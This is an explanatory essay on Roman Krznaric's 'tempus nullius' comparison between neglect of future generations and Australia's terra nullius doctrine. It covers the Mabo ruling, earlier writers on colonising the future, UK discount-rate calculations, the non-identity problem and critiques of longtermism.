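# Roman Krznaric's "tempus nullius" and the charge of colonising the future

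## Where the comparison with terra nullius comes from

*Tempus nullius*, Latin for "nobody's time", is the philosopher Roman Krznaric's phrase for treating the future as if no one will live in it. He models it on *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", the doctrine under which Britain took Australia without recognising that its inhabitants owned any of it. He compares present societies to colonisers because they dump nuclear waste, ecological damage and technological risk on later people who cannot object. He made the full case in his book *The Good Ancestor* (2020).

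Krznaric's comparison draws on a disputed piece of Australian legal history and on a way of talking about the future that was already several decades old when he adopted it.

### Nobody's land

Before James Cook sailed for the Pacific in 1768, the president of the Royal Society advised him in writing that the people he might meet were the legal possessors of their regions, and that no European nation had a right to settle among them without their voluntary consent. Cook nevertheless declared the east coast of Australia a British possession on 22 August 1770, as the National Library of Australia recounts. In January 1788 a British fleet landed convicts, marines and officials at Sydney Cove, and the colony of New South Wales spread from there. The Crown made no treaty for the land and did not buy it.

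English law sorted colonies by how the Crown had acquired them. In a conquered or ceded country, the existing law stayed in force until the Crown changed it. A different rule applied to land acquired by settlement if it was "desert and uncultivated". The Advocate, a Canadian lawyers' magazine, explains that English property law then applied, because the courts assumed the place had no land law or tenure of its own. Britain put its Australian colonies in this category. Farming was important to the argument because John Locke had taught that people come to own land by tilling and improving it, and the colonisers saw little in Australia that they would call tillage.

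Treating Australia as terra nullius did not require anyone to believe that the continent was empty. In 1835 John Batman negotiated a treaty with Wurundjeri elders, in what is now Victoria, to take their land in exchange for goods. The colonial government declared the treaty void because, according to the National Library of Australia's *Challenging terra nullius*, it presumed that the Wurundjeri owned the land. The officials could hardly have doubted that the Wurundjeri existed, but they refused to recognise their title to the land.

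The law changed in 1992, when the High Court of Australia decided *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, a case that Eddie Koiki Mabo and other Meriam people had brought over their islands in the Torres Strait. The court ruled that Australia had not been terra nullius when the British settled it, and that the common law recognises a form of native title wherever governments have not extinguished it. The ruling changed property law but did not question British sovereignty. In *terra nullius is a lie*, the Aboriginal education organisation Wingaru quotes Justice Brennan's statement that the Crown's acquisition of sovereignty "cannot be challenged in an Australian municipal court", meaning a domestic one. Along with sovereignty, the Crown had acquired "radical title", an underlying title to all land that can coexist with native title. Wingaru adds that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people still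 bear the burden of proving that their rights survived.

The Latin phrase may not have been in use during the dispossession. Gale's *Terra Nullius* (2025) traces the term to Roman law but also reports Michael Connor's opposing argument in his article *Error Nullius*. Connor argued that the term had gone unused for most of history until the historian Henry Reynolds redefined it in 1987, wrongly merging meanings from several fields into a slogan against colonial oppression. Connor said that the colonial courts and the Privy Council in London never referred to it, and that the British government did not use it when explaining why it had taken the continent.

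Some people with no wish to defend colonisation agree with Connor about the vocabulary. *Engineering Territory*, a study of Silicon Valley's plans for space colonies, also says that the term was not in wide use until the twentieth century, and it treats the misattribution as harmful for a quite different reason, which is that it creates a legal straw man. The worry seems to be that if dispossession needed a belief in empty land, then settling somewhere that really is empty looks innocent. On this account, colonists took land that Indigenous communities did not think of as property and turned it into territory, in plots that someone could own, and people can do the same to outer space.

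Connor's point is about the name, and it does little to excuse the practice, because the "desert and uncultivated" rule denied Aboriginal ownership whatever lawyers called it. The point also mostly doesn't apply to Krznaric. In the essay that introduced his comparison, which A/UK's *We urgently need "a politics for future generations"* quotes at length, he writes of a doctrine "now known as terra nullius", which makes no claim about the language of 1788.

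His descriptions of what the doctrine did are less consistent. In the same essay, he writes that Britain treated Indigenous people as if they did not exist *or* had no claims on the land. In *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?*, Krznaric (2020) writes that the British treated the continent as if no Indigenous people were there when they arrived. Batman's treaty fits the description that includes denied claims, but is evidence against the one that mentions only absence. The difference matters for the analogy because the Wurundjeri were present and had their claims denied, whereas the people of the year 2200 are absent. The Australian case therefore cannot show whether absent people have claims at all.

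### Earlier talk of colonising the future

Krznaric, who is Australian, told Caspar Henderson in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking* that "the language of colonisation is very much in our upbringing". He was including Tim Flannery, the Australian scientist who wrote *The Future Eaters* (1994), an ecological history of Australia and its neighbours. Henderson brought up the book, and Krznaric called it really important, partly because it expresses the metaphor that people have colonised the future by consuming the natural wealth of later generations. He therefore credits Flannery with the metaphor, but not with the Latin phrase.

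Flannery's book is an awkward precursor to an argument about British colonialism, because his future eaters include the first people to reach Australia as well as the Europeans who came tens of thousands of years later. He blamed the first arrivals' hunting for the loss of the continent's giant animals, though researchers still dispute that explanation.

Several writers spoke of colonising the future before Krznaric did, and most had a different wrong in mind. He objects mainly to *colonising by neglect*, which means harming future people by ignoring them, as when a society passes on its waste or risks. The older complaints, in which the wronged people were often already alive, come closer to *colonising by design*, in which some people decide what world others will live in, perhaps with the best intentions.

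Robert Jungk, an Austrian writer, complained that a tiny group of people was colonising the future while other citizens moved into whatever this elite had shaped. With Norbert Müllert he wrote *Future Workshops*, a guide to meetings where people air their grievances, imagine alternatives and plan how to get them. Spinuzzi (2003), in *Reading:: Future Workshops*, thought it read like "a breathless political tract", and quotes its premise that the man in the street has "practically no say" over jobs, the environment or the shape of the future. One early workshop took place in Eisenheim, a German mining village that faced demolition to make way for high-rise buildings. The residents cleaned up an old coal wash-house and in a day produced dozens of proposals, including a park, a lending library and a notice board for complaints about the estate's management. Jungk's remedy works because the people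 being colonised can attend the workshops, which the residents of 2200 cannot do, although someone can speak for them.

The sociologist Anthony Giddens used the word "colonised" with hardly any accusation, because the territory he meant was uncertainty, which no one in particular loses. In *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991), he argued that modern societies keep drawing the future into the present by organising knowledge about it, and that thinking in terms of risk is central to this. "A territory, as it were, is carved out and colonised," he wrote, adding at once that such colonisation can never be complete, because risk assessment is imperfect and institutions keep changing.

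In *Colonising the future* (1993), by contrast, Ziauddin Sardar identified specific losers, non-Western societies. He criticised futures studies, the field that grew up around forecasting and long-range planning after the Second World War. He argued that it began as an offshoot of American military and intelligence research, and that by the 1980s it mostly served Western control of non-Western societies. He thought even futurists who admired Eastern thought were borrowing it to repair a Western outlook.

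Much of Sardar's evidence comes from bibliographies and lists of futurists. The first issue of a UNESCO reference guide carried four bibliographies, on world futures, the environment, peace and the regions of the world, and he found only one entry by a non-Western writer in them. *What Futurists Believe*, a study for corporate subscribers, began with a list of 125 futurists and ended with 17, all of them white men and most of them American. It left out non-Western thinkers on the grounds that futurists in the United States knew them less well. This is good evidence about who counted as an authority, but weaker evidence that the field was deciding the future of the countries it ignored. For the latter, Sardar relies on a briefer claim that an American report, not local people, had set the priorities of national plans such as Malaysia's *Vision 2020*.

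Sardar ended by arguing that scholars of the Orient had colonised the history of non-Western peoples, anthropologists their cultures and development experts their present, which left the future as "the last frontier". He also remarked that one author of a futures course, who worked in Melbourne, could have looked out of his window and seen the wisdom culture of Aboriginal Australians struggling to survive, and he asked whether they had no role in Australia's future. Krznaric uses Indigenous Australians as a comparison, while Sardar includes them among the people whose future is at stake.

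The nearest forerunner of Krznaric's argument is the work of Barbara Adam, a sociologist of time at Cardiff University. In *Minding Futures*, Adam (2004) wrote that industrial societies have "extensively colonised the future" to tame uncertainty, which they turn into risks they can calculate from a known past. Here she is close to Giddens. But she thought this method had stopped working because the power to affect the future had outgrown the ability to know it. Nuclear power and genetic modification have effects that extend far beyond what can be predicted from the past. She therefore saw colonising the future as an attempt at control that results in neglect.

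Adam then turned to politics, where elected governments hold office for four or five years but make decisions about nuclear, chemical and biological technologies that will outlast them by millennia. The consequences fall on a chain of generations "without vote, voice or advocates to speak for them". Adam compared this with discounting, the economists' practice of giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it falls. A government answers only to its own electorate, so it too gives less weight to a hazard the further in the future it lies. Krznaric made most of these points fifteen years later in his case against democratic short-termism, the habit of putting near-term results ahead of larger or more lasting ones later.

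She and her colleague Christopher Groves also wrote about an "empty" future in a 2007 book, and readers who come to it from Krznaric can easily misread the word. In *Emptying the future*, Groves (2016) drew on the book to explain a dispute over a gas pipeline that the network operator National Grid built across south Wales between 2003 and 2008. The company forecast demand by projecting past trends forward, and planners then compared outcomes on a common scale, such as the cost of building against the expected cost of running short. Treated this way, the future becomes a series of decision points at which planners can lay a new map over the old one. This made it harder to raise the question of whether to reduce demand.

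People along the route in Wales had their own expectations of the future, tied to particular hills and lanes. One campaigner compared the pipeline to a huge serpent going through every room of a beautiful house. Emptying the future, in Groves's sense, means clearing it of such attachments so that someone else can plan it. This resembles the making of territory in Australia rather closely, and it affected people who were already alive.

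### The essay of 2019

Krznaric's earliest known use of *tempus nullius* is in a March 2019 essay for BBC Future, which A/UK quotes. Someone else may have used the phrase earlier, since the pun is an obvious one for anyone who knows Australian history. In the essay, which was about democracy, he blamed "political presentism" on electoral cycles, lobbyists and, most of all, the fact that representative government ignores people who do not exist yet. He wrote that in a decade as a political scientist, it had never occurred to him that future generations are disenfranchised as slaves and women once were.

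Krznaric then compared this omission to colonialism. In the passage that A/UK reproduces, he wrote that we treat the future "like a distant colonial outpost devoid of people", which we plunder and use as a dump for ecological degradation, technological risk, nuclear waste and public debt. We treat it, in his account, as an "empty time" and an unclaimed territory. He called for a democratic revolution that "decolonises the future" and pointed to the beginnings of one in Wales, Finland and Japan.

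Krznaric changed the claim slightly over the next year. By July 2020 he had dropped public debt from the list and named "humankind" as the coloniser, although he added that the attitude prevails "particularly in high-income countries". The qualification matters because a charge against all humankind would put the descendants of both British colonisers and Aboriginal Australians on the colonising side.

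### Longtermism

Krznaric sometimes calls his own position "long-termism", which is easily confused with longtermism, a view that philosophers at Oxford named in the late 2010s. His position is better called long-term thinking. Longtermists hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and the strong form, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended, makes it the key one. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues from three premises: people matter no less for being born later, there may be very many future people, and people alive now can affect how those lives go. Krznaric gives an estimate of 6.75 trillion births over the next 50,000 years if this century's birth rate holds, compared with some 100 billion people who lived and died in the past 50,000. The strong form needs further support, above all some confidence that the far-future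 effects of present actions are large and predictable enough to outweigh what the same effort could do today. Krznaric accepts the three basic premises, so his disagreement with the longtermists must be about what the future should contain and who should decide it.

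## What The Good Ancestor argues against short-termism

Most of the argument of *The Good Ancestor* does not depend on the colonial comparison. What the living do now will burden people born in the coming centuries, who cannot vote against it, protest, sue or take their business elsewhere. Krznaric concludes that the living rule over future people without representing them.

In the 2020 podcast interview *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, Krznaric told Mason that future people can't throw themselves in front of the King's horse like a suffragette, block a bridge in Alabama or join Gandhi's Salt March. In this respect they are worse placed than the colonised peoples he compares them with, who could resist and often did.

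Krznaric gives three arguments for why the living should care about future generations, each named after an object. One, the Scales, is that future people will far outnumber the living. About 7.7 billion people were alive when he was writing, and he estimates that 6.75 trillion will be born. He gets that estimate by multiplying about 135 million births a year by 50,000 years. If people live to about 80, this implies that the world population will stay near 11 billion throughout that period.

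Nobody can forecast how many people will be born, but the conclusion doesn't need much precision. With half as many births, future people would still outnumber the living by more than 400 to one. An early extinction would invalidate the calculation, and the result depends heavily on the time horizon. Without that halving, the next 200 years would bring 27 billion births, or three and a half for each person alive now, which is enough to support an argument about rising seas.

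Krznaric takes the Arrow from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a person there. The archer should have known that there might be people in the wood, so being unable to see or identify the victim is no excuse. Parfit thought the same about victims who are distant in time, and Krznaric applies this to nuclear waste, which he pictures as an arrow that stays in flight for millennia. The Baton extends the Golden Rule across generations, so that people should treat later generations as they would want earlier ones to have treated them. People now wish that their ancestors had not left them colonial-era racism and an economy built on fossil fuels, so they should not pass on comparable burdens.

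Krznaric's arguments don't establish how much the living should give up for future generations, and 150 million children were at risk of dying from malnutrition when he wrote. He replies that helping people today overlaps with protecting future generations, because today's children are part of the future and a clean atmosphere benefits everyone. Some policies do help both groups, but money spent on a sea wall that will matter in 2150 can't also feed a hungry child this year. If we relied only on the argument that trillions of people are yet to be born, we would choose the sea wall nearly every time. Krznaric asks whether the living should sacrifice "a little or a lot", but he doesn't give an amount and turns instead to the method economists use to find one.

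### Discounting

Krznaric calls discounting "almost a pure expression of the colonisation of the future". He says governments rarely back long-term projects because discounting makes benefits more than about 50 years away negligible. He told Mason that such benefits are "basically not taken into account".

Discounting is compound interest in reverse. The present value of a cost *t* years from now is that cost divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At a constant 3.5%, the divisor after 100 years is about 31, so £1 million of damage then is worth about £32,000 today. A government that used this rate would refuse to spend more than that now to prevent the damage.

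The British government's rate falls as the horizon lengthens, because officials are unsure what the right rate will be later on. HM Treasury's February guidance, *Discounting* (2026), set 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125. On that schedule the same damage is worth about £51,000. In November, the University of York (2026) reported that the Treasury had cut the headline rate to 3%. The cut followed *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, by the economists Freeman and Groom (2026), which also recommended 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for the next 50 years. Their full schedule would raise the value of the damage to about £78,000.

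The February schedule did count benefits beyond 50 years, but it discounted them heavily. £1 of benefit in year 50 was still worth almost 20p. If a project yields the same benefit every year for 125 years, the years after the fiftieth supply 60% of the benefits and about a fifth of the present value, which can easily decide a close case. Krznaric's argument is much stronger for nuclear waste. The lowest rates in the February guidance, which were for testing very long projects, fell to 0.86% after 300 years. Even at those rates, £1 million of damage in 1,000 years is valued at about £9 today.

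Economists have a reply to the charge of injustice, which is that later people will probably be richer. The February rate of 3.5% had three parts:

- 0.5% for "pure time preference", or plain impatience;
- 1% for the risk of a catastrophe that upsets everyone's plans;
- 2% for the expected growth in what each person consumes, on the assumption that an extra pound matters less to people who already have more.

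Growth of 2% a year would make people about seven times richer in a century, and the Treasury assumed that an extra pound would then do each of them about a seventh as much good. The allowance for catastrophe shrinks the present value of the damage by a further factor of about 2.7. Impatience shrinks it by a factor of about 1.6, the smallest of the three, but it is the only one that gives people less weight simply because they live later.

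This weakens Krznaric's appeal to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that discounting later generations' welfare was "ethically indefensible". Ramsey was objecting to impatience, and his objection doesn't rule out the growth term in the formula that bears his name, which combines impatience with growth. The growth term also fits badly with *tempus nullius*, since officials who expect the people of 2126 to be seven times richer are assuming that those people will exist.

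Krznaric answers that he can't see how any amount of money in your pocket could reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. It's a good answer, and economists already accept part of it. The Treasury left the growth term out when it discounted effects on health, because an extra year of life is not worth less to a rich person. For nature, Freeman and Groom support leaving the rate alone and raising the price that officials put on ecosystems as they become scarcer. This should work for a wetland if the price is right, but it is hard to know the right price for an ice sheet.

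| How officials discount | £1 million of damage in 100 years is worth today |
|---|---|
| Constant 3.5% | £32,000 |
| February 2026 schedule | £51,000 |
| February 2026 schedule, without impatience | £77,000 |
| Schedule recommended in June 2026 | £78,000 |
| February 2026 schedule for effects on health | £276,000 |

The growth assumption is also open to doubt. Freeman and Groom judged 2% out of date because it reflected average growth between 1949 and 1999, and recommended 1.5%. They also took half a percentage point off the discount rate to account for rare disasters, because money put aside now would be worth most to people made poorer by a disaster.

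Two of Freeman and Groom's other recommendations come closer to what Krznaric wants than a lower rate does. They would have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of projects that span generations, period by period, so that people can argue about fairness separately. For nuclear decommissioning, and for anything that lasts more than 125 years, they would ask for a full analysis of who gains and who loses instead of relying on a standard rate. Similarly, a working group of the IFoA, the professional body for Britain's actuaries, said in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) that policymakers should be able to see which generations bear the costs and risks. However, Freeman and Groom would scrap the check in which officials recalculate the figures for long projects with impatience set to zero, because they think the Treasury should have one best view of social welfare.

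### Speaking for people who are absent

*The Good Ancestor* offers six ways to think long term, which Jones (2020), in *Book Review*, sorts into pairs for imagining, caring and planning. The six are deep-time humility (seeing a human life against the age of the Earth), a legacy mindset, intergenerational justice, cathedral thinking (starting projects one will not live to finish), holistic forecasting (mapping several possible paths for civilisation) and a transcendent goal for the species. Krznaric chooses one-planet thriving as that goal, which means living well within the Earth's limits.

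Krznaric wants new institutions as well as these habits of mind. His favourite is the citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations. He would like one to replace the House of Lords. He agrees that elected politicians should lose control of some long-term questions, but he doesn't want experts to take control instead. He complained to Mason that former investment bankers held more than half the seats on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee.

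In Japan, the Future Design movement brings residents together to plan for their town. Half of them speak as themselves, while the others put on ceremonial robes and speak as residents of a later year such as 2060. Krznaric says that the second group consistently proposes bolder plans. He told Manouvrier, in *Think long term, act short term*, that people in the town of Yahaba agreed to pay 6% more for water so that their grandchildren would have sound pipes. Such meetings clearly can make people more generous. It is less clear that they represent future residents, because the people speaking for 2060 are guessing, and nobody can check the guess. The guess is probably safe when it concerns water pipes, but a guess about what later people should value would be much less safe.

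Krznaric also wants legal rights for future people. His main precedent is a 1993 case in which a lawyer named Oposa sued the Philippine government on behalf of 43 children over licences to log old-growth forest. The country's Supreme Court ruled that the children could sue for themselves and for generations yet unborn. It did not cancel the licences, though Krznaric says that Oposa won. Living children had to stand in for the unborn, as they do in most cases of this kind.

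Some people who worry about the long term have given up on democracy. Krznaric mentioned to Mason that the scientist James Lovelock once proposed suspending it temporarily to deal with the ecological crisis. Krznaric answers them with the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which scores countries on policies that should help later generations. These include environmental policies such as cutting carbon emissions and deforestation, social policies such as investing in health and education, and economic policies such as reducing wealth inequality. Authoritarian states generally score badly, and he names Russia, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as examples. He treats China and Singapore as outliers.

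The index is decent evidence against the idea that dictators, freed from elections, will plan for the long term, but much weaker evidence that democracy causes good scores. Democracies tend to be richer, and a rich country can pay for clinics and schools under most kinds of government. The policies Krznaric lists also leave out nuclear waste and technological risk, two of the three burdens in his complaint about *tempus nullius*. A ranking only compares countries with one another, so the best of them may still be passing on far more harm than it should. Krznaric would accept that point, since he thinks democracies "could perform a hell of a lot better".

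### Whether it is colonisation

Unlike the people Britain dispossessed in Australia, future people do not yet exist, and which of them ever will depends on what the living do. Parfit discusses this difficulty in the same book as the arrow, and one of his examples is nuclear waste. A community chooses a cheap energy policy and buries the waste where no earthquake will disturb it for centuries. The policy changes where people work and whom they meet, so different couples have children, at different times. After a few centuries, no one alive would have been born under the safer policy. Then an earthquake breaks open the store and kills thousands.

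If the victims' lives were worth living until then, it is hard to say that the policy left them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It weakens the parallel with the arrow, since the man in the wood would have been fine if nobody had shot. It is also a problem for the Baton, because anyone who wishes the industrial revolution had gone differently is wishing for a world in which they would not exist. The Scales mostly avoids the problem, because it can be used to compare how well people's lives go without asking whether they are the same people. Parfit thought the problem should make no moral difference, though he never found a theory that fully explained why.

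Krznaric's best defence is that one can wrong people without leaving them worse off overall. A woman killed by radiation from carelessly buried waste has a complaint against those who buried it, even if she owes them her existence. The Australian comparison supports this. British settlement also changed who met whom, so no Indigenous Australian born this century would have existed without it, yet hardly anyone thinks this cancels their claims to land. But those claims usually depend on membership of a people that existed before the British came, as the Meriam did in the Mabo case. Some of the people of 2200 will belong to communities that exist today, but future people as a whole are not a community, and nobody has yet taken anything from them that they once held.

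Future people will also inherit much that they are glad to have, just as Krznaric says people today owe their crops to the first farmers of Mesopotamia and their medicine to earlier researchers. Defenders of empire used to point to its railways, and critics usually reply that railways do not excuse taking a country without asking. Krznaric can give the same reply, but it is weaker in his case because nobody can ask the people of 2200, whereas Britain could have sought consent, as the president of the Royal Society advised Cook to do. The same decision also often produces both the benefit and the burden. A nuclear power station, for example, leaves later people waste but spares them some carbon dioxide. His charge is strongest when later people would reject the burden even after counting the benefits that came with it, as with waste in a leaking store.

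Krznaric sometimes stretches the idea of colonising the future to cover people who are already alive. He described Brexit to Manouvrier as "active colonization", because most voters over 65 supported it, most under 30 opposed it, and teenagers who came of age in the next four years had no say. But those teenagers could march at the time and vote later to undo the result. Every election excludes people who are slightly too young. If that makes a vote colonial, the word no longer distinguishes future generations, who can't answer back at all, from people who are just too young to vote.

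Krznaric's call to decolonise the future is also open to a quite different objection, which predates his book. In *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), the education scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued that decolonisation means giving Indigenous people back their land and their ways of life. They said that using the word for other good causes lets settlers feel innocent while they keep the land. Replacing the House of Lords with an assembly would not return land to anyone.

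In his defence, Krznaric says that Indigenous Australians still struggle against the legacy of *terra nullius*, so he isn't treating the original wrong as finished. He also credits Indigenous thought with some of his ideas, including the Māori concept of *whakapapa*, a lineage that joins the dead, the living and the unborn. These points answer a charge of indifference better than they answer Tuck and Yang, who were writing about land. The simplest remedy would be for him to drop the word "decolonise", because a promise to decolonise the future takes over the name of a demand that Indigenous people are still making. His argument would lose very little, since he could still say that the living treat the future as colonisers treated Australia, a comparison that people can test and reject.

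The reviewers were mostly untroubled by this. Jones, a British science writer, adopted the metaphor, writing that we "selfishly colonise" the future with the consequences of short-term decisions. He worried that only people who already agreed with the book would read it. Resilience's *The Good Ancestor* (2021), an enthusiastic review on an environmental website, doubted that anyone would dispute the book's main point, that decisions should take account of people who have no voice.

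In *Interaction with The Good Ancestor*, Gess (2022), an evolutionary biologist at a museum in South Africa's Eastern Cape, noted that Krznaric draws on "metaphors of the liberation of oppressed colonised people". He did not object to this, and accepted that future people suffer a latent oppression. He was more bothered that the book is a product of the intellectual class of a rich country, which he called its greatest limitation and says Krznaric admits. He thought few people in the poorer parts of the global south would read it by paraffin lamplight. But he also treated this as partly a recommendation, since the book most clearly addressed the educated classes of Europe and America, who had done most to bring on the disaster. He also found no detailed plan in it for getting from the present system to the one Krznaric wants.

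## How the charge was turned on longtermism and technological visions

Krznaric is clearer about the futures he distrusts than about how to reach the one he wants. He discussed three of the former with Mason: techno-escape, techno-split and techno-fix. He knows many people who hope for such futures, partly because he is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that encourages thinking in millennia.

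### Escape, split and fix

Techno-escape is the hope that humanity will survive by settling other planets. Krznaric finds it attractive and romantic, and objects mostly to its timing. He thinks people should learn to live within the Earth's limits before they leave it, as a good mountaineer sees to the base camp before trying the peak. After that, he says, "we can do as much terraforming of Mars as we like" (remaking the planet so that people can live on it). Advocates of settlement would answer that a colony is most useful while the Earth is still in danger. That's fair in principle, but a Martian town that depended on supplies from Earth would not survive long after a catastrophe on Earth, and a self-sufficient one is a long way off.

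Techno-split is the prospect that some people will enhance themselves until they are no longer quite the same kind of human as everyone else. They might stop their cells from ageing, put chips in their brains or upload their minds to computers. Krznaric thinks some enhancement is more or less inevitable and worries that the rich will get it first. Following the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he says that the enhanced might treat everyone else as nineteenth-century colonisers treated their subjects. Here, unlike in *tempus nullius*, the colonisers would be future people and their victims would live alongside them. Krznaric partly doubts this himself, because he expects the enhanced people of the next two centuries to still fall in love and get anxious, so that others will recognise them as "we". But the British shared these traits with Aboriginal Australians and still took their land.

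Techno-fix is the belief that people can carry on as they are because technology will deal with the consequences. Krznaric's example is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. There is no other planet to test it on first, and he fears that an attempt could stop the Asian monsoons and kill billions of people. He thinks the living have no right to impose such a risk on future generations. Of his three visions, this one fits *tempus nullius* best, because he already lists technological risk among the things that people dump on the future. But ruling out geoengineering also leaves future generations at risk from the warming it might have prevented. Krznaric would instead rely on an economic revolution in which countries stop pursuing GDP growth and cut their carbon emissions, so his case against geoengineering depends on how likely that revolution is to come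 in time.

Krznaric's own goal is one-planet thriving. He thinks a species needs a *telos*, or ultimate aim, just as a person does. He took the idea behind this goal from Janine Benyus, who writes about what people can learn from nature. She observes that no animal can look after its descendants ten thousand generations away, but it can take care of the place that will. By Krznaric's figure, humanity uses about 1.6 Earths a year, which is more than the planet can renew.

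Krznaric told Mason that humanity needs a single goal "no matter how plural the future is", which sounds like deliberately colonising the future. He replies that other visions of the future can mostly fit within that goal. This is convincing about the climate and the soil, because people need a habitable planet for almost anything they might want to do. It is less convincing about economic growth, since later people might want more growth than he does and find a way to have it within the Earth's limits.

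### Whom the long term is for

Krznaric doesn't think long-term thinking is good in itself, and he would ask people who plan far ahead, "who are you being an ancestor for?" In *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, Darmody asked him whether colonial explorers had thought they were being good ancestors by enriching their own nations. He answered with other people who planned far ahead for the benefit of a few. Hitler wanted a Thousand Year Reich, the rulers of North Korea want to pass their power down the generations, and Gus Levy of the investment bank Goldman Sachs said its people were greedy, but "long term greedy". Even Norway troubles him. It built a seed vault for the world that should last a thousand years, and it saves money for future Norwegians, but it also sells oil and gas that will harm future people everywhere.

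Longtermists can answer that question better than Norway can. They count people equally wherever and whenever they live, which is the universal concern Krznaric asks for. He didn't name any longtermists to Darmody, and *The Good Ancestor* came out two years before MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Other people made the case against MacAskill, his Oxford colleague Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk".

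Critics of longtermism needed a different charge, because it would be odd to accuse longtermists of treating the future as nobody's time when they talk so much about the people who might live in it. Critics can still say that longtermists would decide too much on behalf of future people, or that they neglect people alive now.

### An empty space to fill

Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, comes closest to the language of *tempus nullius*. Kessler argues that longtermists treat the future as an "empty and universal space" in which to produce value, meaning whatever makes lives good, such as happiness. On what philosophers call the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of value, so an unsettled galaxy is room for many more happy people.

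*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of MacAskill's book by the philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author, gives an example of where the total view can lead. A hundred people have 100 units of happiness each, 10,000 in all. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring the total to 20,000. Adding 20,000 people with one unit each would bring it to 30,000, so on the total view it is better to add them, even though their lives would be barely worth living. A longtermist can avoid this result by counting only wellbeing above a certain level, or by averaging wellbeing instead of adding it up. Many people would go further and say that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Anyone who accepts that can still care about the people of 2200, but has much less reason to want to fill the galaxy with people.

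Kessler's idea of an empty future is nearly the reverse of Krznaric's. Krznaric uses *tempus nullius* to describe how the living overlook people who will exist, whereas Kessler describes longtermists as treating the future as a place where nobody has to exist and asking how many people could fit. Kessler's version resembles the emptied future that Groves found in the planning of the Welsh gas pipeline.

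Most of Kessler's article, though, is about the living and the dead. It argues that longtermists make them seem less important by making the future so large. Among other evidence, it cites a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote that saving a life in a rich country is, other things being equal, substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more. Kessler says longtermists forget colonial history, which helps to explain who is rich. Kessler suggests that researchers start with the Codrington Plantation in Barbados, where slavery produced wealth for All Souls College in Oxford, later Derek Parfit's college. That connection doesn't count against longtermists in particular, because Krznaric drew on Parfit too, for his arrow example.

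Kemper (2024) argues in *Deep Time and Microtime* that technology companies use up the deep past through extraction and "appropriate" the deep future, while their founders pay for longtermist institutes that make it all look far-sighted. Digital devices work in millionths of a second but depend on minerals that took billions of years to form, and one company drilled through the Allegheny Mountains to save 1.3 milliseconds on financial trades between Chicago and New York. The evidence for the damage is good, but the evidence about motive is thinner, since rich people can fund a philosophy simply because they believe it.

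Kemper's main symbol of this hypocrisy is the Long Now Foundation's 10,000 Year Clock, to which Jeff Bezos gave $42 million. Krznaric admires the clock and has called it a "secular altarpiece" to a civilisation that thinks long term. A critique based on the clock therefore applies to Krznaric's allies as well as MacAskill's.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Crary (2023) accuses longtermists of neglecting present suffering. MacAskill and Ord rank climate change below artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to kill everyone. Crary replies that climate change is already killing and uprooting people, mostly "racialised and Indigenous groups" whom earlier injustices left vulnerable. She also attacks Beckstead's argument, but reports that he later added a note to it. The note denies that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves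 and says that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

Crary's charge of neglect is strongest when longtermists must choose between causes. It is weaker as a claim about the government policies they support, because MacAskill also wants to leave coal and oil in the ground. His reason is that survivors of a collapse might need the fuel to rebuild. Read and his co-author dislike that reason, but it supports the same policy.

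None of these three critics cites Krznaric, and none accuses longtermists of colonising the future. When they write of colonisation by longtermists, they mean settling space. Crary even mocks MacAskill for presenting longtermism as an extension of the civil rights and women's suffrage movements, a comparison close to what Krznaric says about the disenfranchised people of the future.

Other writers make the charge of colonising by design, though they don't call it that. Read and his co-author agree with MacAskill that the present tyrannises the future, but warn that longtermists could set up a "new tyranny" by fixing their own values in place. In *Dreaming in millennia*, a blog post of June 2026, Wenzlhuemer argues that ideas of a good life have changed so much that nobody should shape the next few thousand years by today's ideas. Krznaric would probably agree, although his plea for a single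 goal is open to a milder version of the same complaint.

### What a very large number does

Krznaric's estimate of nearly 7 trillion future people covers 50,000 years on Earth. Kessler reports Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^45 for the Milky Way alone. Kessler calls these future beings humans but adds that the figure depends on space settlement and on transhumanism, the project of moving beyond the human body. Read and his co-author describe the same 10^45 as "digital people" living in computer simulations.

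Nearly all of the 10^45 people would have to be digital. Kessler puts the number of habitable planets in the galaxy at more than 250 million. If ordinary humans lived on 250 million planets for a trillion years, reaching 10^45 people would take about 30 million billion times as many births per planet each year as Earth has now.

Numbers like this matter because longtermists often compare actions by expected value, which multiplies the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) compares a billion people in extreme poverty with the 10^23 people who, by Bostrom's calculation, could exist if humans settled the nearby galaxies. Helping just 0.00000000001% of the larger group means helping 10 billion people, which would count for more than helping everyone in the smaller group. A tiny chance of saving everyone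 in the larger group could also count for more. The table gives the reduction in extinction risk that would count for as much as saving a billion people today, if survival guaranteed the whole population and a new life counted for as much as a life saved.

| Where people might live | Future people | Reduction in risk worth a billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, for 50,000 years | 6.75 trillion | 1 in 6,750 |
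| The nearby galaxies | 10^23 | 1 in 10^14 |
| The Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^45 | 1 in 10^36 |

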